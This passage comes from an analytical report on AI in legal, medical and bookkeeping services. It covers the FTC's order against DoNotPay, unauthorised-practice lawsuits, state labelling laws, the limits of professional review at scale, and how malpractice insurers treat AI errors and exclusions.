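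Bookkeeping is regulated even more loosely, because American states generally do not require a licence for it. No professional has to sign an AI bookkeeper's work, so it can misclassify a year's expenses and the error may surface only when an accountant prepares the tax return. By contrast, only a licensed auditor or firm can sign an audit report. Published error or complaint rates for AI tax and bookkeeping services are hard to find.

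### Platforms without a licence

DoNotPay called itself "the world's first robot lawyer" and sold subscriptions for help with legal documents and disputes. In September 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, charged that the company had never tested whether the product performed like a human lawyer and had not hired lawyers to check its output. DoNotPay claimed that one feature could find hundreds of legal violations on a small business's website using only the customer's email address.

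The FTC finalized its order against DoNotPay in February 2025, and the order remains the leading American action of this kind. DoNotPay had to pay $193,000, notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and stop claiming that its service performs like a professional unless it has evidence. The company did not admit wrongdoing.

The FTC's order regulates only advertising, so DoNotPay can go on selling documents that no lawyer has read as long as it describes them honestly. The company had been selling for years before the FTC acted. A licensing regulator would have asked about testing before the first sale, as the SRA did over eight months with Garfield.

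Private lawsuits have been less effective. MillerKing, an Illinois law firm, sued DoNotPay for practising law without a licence, but a federal judge dismissed the case in November 2023 because the firm could not show that it had lost any business. Competitors often can't show such harm, and customers who were harmed may not know it.

Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in March 2026. The insurer says that ChatGPT helped a woman try to reopen a disability case she had already settled, and that the insurer had to pay lawyers to respond to her many filings. It argues that ChatGPT's help amounted to practising law without a licence. OpenAI says the claim has no merit, and no public ruling seems to have decided the point.

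Courts have applied such laws to software before. In *In re Reynoso* (2007), a federal appeals court held that a website had practised law by choosing bankruptcy exemptions for its customers rather than only copying their answers into a form. By that reasoning, a chatbot that tells someone which motion to file seems closer to practising law than to publishing a book. Texas, by contrast, passed an exemption in 1999 for software that carries a clear statement that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice. Such a disclaimer is easy to add but does not improve the advice.

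States have been quicker to legislate about AI that passes for a health professional. Four laws already in force take rather different approaches:

- California has prohibited AI products since January 2026 from using titles or phrases that imply that a licensed health professional is giving the advice. The health licensing boards can act against the company.
- Nevada has barred companies since July 2025 from claiming that their AI can provide mental health care. It also bars mental health professionals from using AI to treat patients directly, though they may use it for administrative work.
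- Illinois has prohibited AI since August 2025 from providing therapy itself, though licensed therapists may use it for support tasks.
- Utah requires disclosure when people deal with AI in a regulated occupation. The National Law Review notes that later amendments focus on "high-risk" interactions, such as those involving health data.

The Illinois law and part of Nevada's restrict the work AI may do. The other rules mainly stop companies from misleading people about what they are talking to. That is useful because a patient who believes a doctor wrote an answer has less reason to check it. But a chatbot that complies with a labelling law can still give dangerous advice, and such a law would probably not have helped the man who poisoned himself with bromide, since he knew he was using ChatGPT.

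### How much review one person can give

Suppose one accountable professional spends six hours a day on review for 220 days a year, or 79,200 minutes in total. The table divides that time among three caseloads. It is an illustration and does not describe any of the companies above.

| Outputs a year | One reviewer reads everything | Five reviewers read everything | One reviewer reads a 10% sample |
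|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 40 minutes each | Over 3 hours each | Over 6 hours each |
| 20,000 | 4 minutes each | 20 minutes each | 40 minutes each |
| 200,000 | 24 seconds each | 2 minutes each | 4 minutes each |

Four minutes might be enough to check a reminder about an unpaid invoice, but not to read a defence and decide whether the reply to it is right. A reviewer with 24 seconds is signing documents without reviewing them. Garfield's reviewers probably have far more time than that for now. Its team at launch included four solicitors and a barrister. If 600 claims produced ten documents each and those five people did nothing but review them, they would have more than an hour for each document. Review time becomes a problem as these platforms grow, and Doctronic's co-founder already hopes that AI will let doctors manage thousands more patients than they can today.

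Sampling solves part of this problem. Suppose a platform produces 20,000 documents a year and a faulty rule spoils 1% of them. A 10% sample would contain about 20 of the 200 bad documents, so a competent reviewer would almost certainly discover the fault. The platform could then correct the rule, search its records and warn everyone affected. City Law Practice, by contrast, could not say how many cases the owner's brother had worked on.

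The sample will miss most isolated errors. If 20 of the 20,000 documents each contain an unrelated mistake, the sample will include about two of them on average, with a 12% chance of including none. About 18 customers will receive a faulty document that no reviewer has read. A solo practitioner who checks every draft might protect more of them, but only by handling far fewer clients.

Licensed platforms therefore seem better than solo practitioners for narrow, repetitive work in which most errors come from the system and leave a record. The case for them is much weaker when each client's facts are unusual. Named solicitors and doctors give the company someone to blame and a reason to test its software, but they cannot check each output as a second reader normally would once there are more than a few thousand a year.

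The advantage also depends on a regulator that acts on the evidence. Rose (2026), in *SRA review lays bare missed opportunities to act earlier on PM Law*, reports that the SRA had the information it needed to intervene at that group of law firms long before it collapsed. That failure did not involve AI, but a platform with a hidden fault could harm many more clients before a regulator responds. Utah at least publishes its agreements and some of the results. The SRA could require Garfield and LawFairy to publish how many outputs their lawyers checked, how many they changed and how many customers complained. This would take the firms little work because they already keep the records.

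## What malpractice insurers check and what they exclude

A solo practitioner has no partner to catch mistakes. If the practitioner is insured, the insurer has to pay for those mistakes and could in principle do part of a supervisor's job. It can ask how the practice checks its work, charge careless practices more, require certain procedures, exclude some errors from the policy, and help limit the damage after a mistake. But insurers have only recently begun to ask about AI, usually on a renewal form, and they don't normally read a practice's drafts.

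### Why liability gives a firm a reason to check

The standard economic argument for vicarious liability is that individuals often cannot pay for the harm they cause, while their employers can. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lawyer's work on a deal has a 1% chance of containing an error that would cost the client $1 million, and that a second reader who costs $3,000 would halve that chance. The check prevents $5,000 in losses on average, which is more than it costs, but whoever pays for it saves only the share of those losses they would have borne.

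| Who pays for the $3,000 check | Average saving to the payer |
|---|---|
| A firm that can pay the whole $1 million | $5,000 |
| An uninsured solo practitioner with $100,000 to lose | $500 |
| A fully insured solo practitioner whose premium never changes | $0 |
| A fully insured solo practitioner whose premium reflects the check | Up to $5,000 |

If money were the only consideration, the firm would pay for the check but the uninsured solo practitioner would not. Unlike a client, the firm can also read drafts, choose whom to hire and take work away from a careless lawyer. Because the firm must pay for errors even if it supervised reasonably, it has a reason to look for the least expensive way to prevent them.

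Insurance protects the client but can weaken the lawyer's financial reason to check, as the third row shows. Insurers try to restore that reason by varying the premium or by making the practice pay the first part of each claim (the excess or deductible). Practitioners also care about their licences, reputations and clients, so the real differences are smaller than the table shows.

The problem is larger for a platform with little capital because its errors repeat across customers. If a faulty rule cost 1,000 customers $10,000 each, the total loss would be $10 million. A test that cut the chance of such a fault from 2% to 1% would be worth $100,000 to the customers, but only $10,000 to a company with $1 million to lose.

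### Who can practise without insurance

The SRA's indemnity rules require every firm it authorises, including a sole practice, to carry at least £2 million of cover for each claim, or £3 million for most companies and limited liability partnerships. A firm that cannot find an insurer must stop practising after a grace period, so English insurers have power over badly run firms. These rules don't apply to freelance solicitors outside authorised firms, though other SRA rules require those who do reserved legal work to have adequate insurance.

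Oregon and Idaho are the only American states that require lawyers to carry malpractice insurance, according to the Oregon State Bar Professional Liability Fund's *Who We Are*. Oregon has run its own compulsory fund since 1978. Idaho relies on commercial insurers, and the Idaho State Bar's *2018 Malpractice Coverage Requirement* records that its members approved the idea of requiring cover by 51% to 49%. Above the Law, a legal news site, reports that the governing boards of the Washington and California bars both declined to adopt a similar requirement.

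Doctors face stricter rules. *The Politics of Lawyer Regulation* notes that many US states require them to carry liability insurance. British law requires doctors to have indemnity cover, and ICAEW requires its members' accounting firms to have it too.

Estimates of how many lawyers go without cover vary, and they date from before AI was widely used. In Washington, 14% of lawyers in private practice were uninsured. An Idaho bar official interviewed by the insurer ALPS put the share there at 15% to 20% before the state made cover mandatory. The share is much higher among solo practitioners: more than 40% in some states, and 63% in a Texas bar survey cited by Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship. When a solo practitioner is uninsured, no partner reviews the work and no insurer covers a client's claim if it is wrong.

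Clients of an uninsured lawyer may have no practical way to sue. Many can only afford a lawyer who takes a share of the winnings, and these lawyers often decline cases against someone with no insurance and few assets. Illinois has a client protection fund, but according to the Illinois ARDC it covers dishonesty and unearned fees, not negligence. Some states require lawyers to disclose that they are uninsured, but Levin (2016), in *Lawyers Going Bare and Clients Going Blind*, argues that current disclosure rules do not alert clients well enough and that insurance should be compulsory.

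### What a policy pays after an AI error

An insurer might argue that a lawyer who files unread AI output has not provided a professional service, according to ALPS's *Insurance Coverage Issues for Lawyers in the Era of Generative AI*. ALPS adds that deliberately accepting the output unread might also trigger an exclusion for intentional acts. Sean Burke, a broker quoted in IA Magazine's *How Generative AI Is Reshaping Professional Liability Risk for Law Firms*, thinks an insurer would probably treat a brief with six fictitious, unverified cases as "outside the construct of a legal service".

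The argument seems weak under at least some policies. The Oregon State Bar Professional Liability Fund's *2026 PLF Primary Coverage Plan* (2026) covers negligence in "providing or failing to provide" legal services, and a lawyer who should have checked a citation but didn't has failed to provide part of the service. Missing a deadline is also a failure to do the work, and it is a common basis for malpractice claims. None of the plan's 22 exclusions mentions AI. English insurers have even less freedom to deny claims, because the SRA limits them to a fixed list of exclusions that does not include AI. They may exclude computer failures, but not a firm's resulting liability to its clients.

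Policies offer much less cover for court sanctions. The Oregon fund does not pay fines or penalties, though it will pay for a lawyer's defence against some claims for them. It also excludes claims arising from "remedies imposed as sanctions", which seems to include a default judgment like the one against Affable Avenue. This exclusion does not apply if the court sanctioned only the client and the lawyer was merely negligent, but it does apply if the sanction rested on bad faith or misrepresentation. A client whose lawyer misled the judge could therefore lose the case and receive nothing from the lawyer's insurance.

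The fund also does not repay fees. In one of its examples, a lawyer lets a client lose by default, then bills the client $2,500 for getting the judgment set aside. The fund would not cover a claim for that bill. By the same reasoning, a client who paid a lawyer to write a false brief and then to replace it would have to recover both fees from the lawyer. England's compulsory policies also exclude fines, the costs of disciplinary investigations and fee refunds ordered by the Legal Ombudsman.

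Working alone affects cover most when a lawyer lies about an error. The Oregon plan excludes knowingly wrongful conduct, but it still covers an innocent colleague, and it covers the firm unless a manager took part or knew and did nothing. The English rules also protect innocent colleagues, and treat a company as dishonest only if every director committed or condoned the dishonesty. A solo practitioner has no innocent partner whose cover could pay the client, so even a firm that supervised badly can offer its clients some protection that a solo practitioner cannot.

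An AI error that affects many clients could also exhaust the cover. The Oregon State Bar Professional Liability Fund's *Coverage Plan* limits cover to $300,000 a year, plus $75,000 for defence costs. The fund treats claims as related if they come from one method a practice used for many clients, such as a formula for valuing asbestos cases "with minimum effort". If a faulty AI template harmed 100 clients, they would share at most $300,000, or $3,000 each. The English rules let insurers treat claims arising from one act or omission as a single claim, so a coding error at a platform might leave all its customers sharing one £3 million limit.

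### What insurers ask about AI

On the office-practices checklist in AmTrust's *Lawyers Professional Liability Application*, a firm that allows AI software to draft documents ticks a box and attaches a description. This at least gives the underwriter, who decides whether to offer cover and at what price, something to follow up. Law360's *Best Practices For AI Disclosures In Insurance Applications* describes a Philadelphia Indemnity question about AI revenue. An insurer would be able to use a question like that to identify companies that sell AI, but not lawyers who draft with it.

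Insurers asked English firms more questions in 2026. One owner told the Law Gazette that the renewal form had questions about policies, risk plans and staff use of AI. But Marc Rowson, an insurance broker, said the market was still in its "fact-finding stage" and that insurers mainly wanted to know whether a firm had a risk policy, not what was in it. Burke says the question American insurers ask is largely a matter of ticking a box. He expects firms without written procedures to lose access to the best terms within 12 to 18 months.

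Whether a firm has an AI policy is a poor measure of its risk. Butler Snow and Gordon Rees both had one when they filed false citations, so they could have satisfied an insurer who asked about it. A firm's statement that it doesn't use AI is not very reassuring either. The owner of City Law Practice believed his staff had no way to use AI at work, and would presumably have written that on an insurer's form. Eloise Butterworth, a compliance consultant, told the Law Gazette that insurers will worry more about firms that claim to have banned AI, because their staff are probably using it anyway.

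Browne Jacobson's *Questions professional indemnity insurers should be asking about their clients' AI usage* suggests better questions, such as how a practice will validate and monitor its tools. A useful form would also include questions about who opens each cited case and how the practice records this. The insurer could then request the records for a few recent filings.

In the United States, an insurer can often cancel a policy retroactively if the applicant misstated something important on the application form. Some states allow this even when the mistake was innocent. In England, the insurer must still pay the client even if the firm lied, but it may then seek reimbursement from anyone who knowingly or recklessly misled it. The English rule is fairer to clients, who never see the form.

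### Exclusions and new cover

Most malpractice policies still do not mention AI. Insurance Insider US's *Lawyers test case for professional liability AI risks* reported in May 2026 that brokers had seen some sweeping AI exclusions on lawyers' policies, but these were not widespread. The insurer Hamilton began adding broad AI exclusions to professional policies in 2024. Brokers had also seen such exclusions on policies for architects and medical facilities.

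Berkley wrote the broadest exclusion, an "absolute" one for several kinds of policy, including errors and omissions insurance, which includes malpractice cover. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the exclusion applies to content created with AI and to a policyholder's failure to identify AI content from someone else. A lawyer who never used AI could therefore lose cover for relying on an expert's report that contained sources invented by AI. Because search engines and legal databases now have AI built in, an insurer could try to apply such an exclusion to almost any research error.

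General liability policies are different. They mainly cover injuries, property damage and harms such as defamation, not bad professional advice. Verisk, whose ISO unit writes standard wording for American insurers, released three optional exclusions for generative AI in these policies in January 2026:

- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury.
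- CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from a company's products and completed work.

Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer, told Insurance Journal that insurers were increasingly filing with state regulators for permission to use these forms. As of July 2026, nobody knew how many insurers would adopt them. The forms do not change a law firm's malpractice policy, but they could matter a great deal to an unlicensed health platform that carries only general business insurance. If its chatbot's advice injured a customer, CG 40 47 would remove cover the policy might otherwise have provided.

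Some insurers are adding cover for AI rather than excluding it. OMIC, which insures eye doctors, announced in *Coverage enhancements coming in 2026* (2025) that from January 2026 its malpractice policy would specifically include AI tools used in treating patients. The ABA Journal's *Does your professional liability insurance cover AI mistakes?* reported in early 2025 that the insurer Munich Re offers law firms cover for their own AI losses and for claims by others. Munich Re examines the AI system before it agrees, but it may not check how lawyers use it. Other insurers cap what they will pay for AI losses. A cap can reduce what a policy that never mentioned AI would have paid, even though it may look like an extension of cover.

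Neither insurers nor lawyers can easily pass the loss to the company that made the AI, because software contracts usually limit the supplier's liability. Gatehouse Chambers' *The Ghost in the Machine* (2026) points out that in *Cork v Smith* the supplier could also have relied on the program's repeated warnings to check the rule. Browne Jacobson notes that professional policies commonly exclude losses if the policyholder has signed away the right to recover them from someone else, so a firm could weaken its cover by accepting an AI supplier's standard terms. The SRA's fixed list of permitted exclusions should protect English solicitors from this, but other professions need to check their policies.

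### Claims so far

The best claims data come from a 2026 survey of 13 malpractice insurers by the broker EPIC. Seven reported an increase in AI-related claims over the past year. Eileen Garczynski, who wrote the survey, says insurers had worried about AI in earlier years but had not seen claims (Snape, 2026, *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds*).

The published results do not give the number of AI claims, so an increase could mean two claims instead of one. They also omit what went wrong and how much the insurers paid. The 13 insurers together cover more than 80% of the 200 highest-earning American law firms, so the survey describes large firms much better than solo practitioners. It cannot show whether either group's clients fare worse.

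The survey does suggest that false citations do not cause most of malpractice insurers' losses. Sullivan (2026), in *More claims, bigger losses, new tech risks*, reports that only one of 15 claims of $100 million or more appeared to involve litigation, and that 77% of the insurers named trusts and estates among the three areas that produce the most claims. An AI error in a will could go unnoticed until the client dies, and no judge would check its sources before then. Gatehouse Chambers, in *AI Hallucinations and Professional Liability* (2026), also expects subtler failures, such as a wrong fact in a pleading, to cause greater liability than invented cases.

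Premiums suggest little alarm among insurers. Brown & Brown's *2026 Market Trends* describes the price per lawyer as largely flat, with harder conditions for large firms than for small and mid-sized ones. Flat prices are weak evidence that small firms use AI safely, because competition between insurers also keeps prices down. However, most insurers in EPIC's survey planned to raise their rates in 2026, partly because of rising defence costs.

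### Whether an insurer can replace a supervisor

Insurers have helped to make professional work safer before. In the mid-1980s, American anaesthetists began studying insurers' files on closed claims to learn how patients were harmed, and their professional society adopted standards for monitoring patients. Deaths and malpractice premiums fell in the following years, but better monitoring equipment spread at the same time, so it is hard to say how much studying the files helped. Insurers do not yet seem to have enough claims involving AI errors for a similar study.

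It is unclear how far liability itself prevents errors. Zabinski and Black (2022) studied five states that capped compensation for pain and suffering, and found that preventable injuries in hospitals rose afterwards. Frakes and Jena (2016) found no decline in the quality of care after similar caps. Both studies examined the threat of paying damages, not conditions set by an insurer.

A more direct test for lawyers is possible in Idaho, where perhaps 15% to 20% of private lawyers had to buy insurance in 2018. Researchers could compare complaints about these lawyers before and after the change with complaints about lawyers who were already insured. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

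A discount on malpractice coverage is unlikely to pay for a second reader by itself. The Oregon State Bar Professional Liability Fund's *Who Qualifies for PLF Coverage?* lists a flat charge of $3,500 per lawyer for 2026, with no deductible, so lawyers pay the same amount however careful they are. Even if the fund waived the whole charge for lawyers who had a colleague check their work, the saving would buy less than 12 hours of checking a year at a hypothetical rate of $300 an hour. A modest discount could, however, cover a subscription to a citation checker, and the insurer could ask for the checker's logs.

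Stricter conditions might also lead solo practitioners to drop their insurance. MyShingle's *As If Solos & Smalls Weren't Regulated Enough* (2016), responding to proposals by Levin, argued that many would do so if it became too expensive or troublesome. This objection is strong in the 48 states where they can legally practise uninsured. In Oregon, Idaho and England, a practitioner who wanted to avoid the conditions would usually have to stop practising privately.

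Insurers are probably more useful just after an error. The Oregon fund may spend money to investigate, prevent or repair a problem before anyone makes a claim, and it appoints the lawyer who defends the case. A solo practitioner who discovers a false citation can therefore get help from someone who did not write it, which several of the firms described above failed to arrange in time. The plan also restricts voluntary admissions, which might make a lawyer hesitate to tell the judge. But a lawyer must correct a false statement to a court whether or not the insurer consents, so calling the insurer should not delay the correction.

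If a malpractice policy excluded unchecked AI work, lawyers would have a strong reason to check it, but the client would go unpaid when a lawyer failed to. The English approach is better, because the insurer pays the client first and can then seek repayment from a lawyer who knowingly or recklessly broke the policy's terms. If those terms required lawyers to look up every citation, they would have a reason to do so, and clients would not bear the risk. The SRA's rules already seem to allow such a term, though an insurer would have to inspect some filings to find out whether lawyers were following it.
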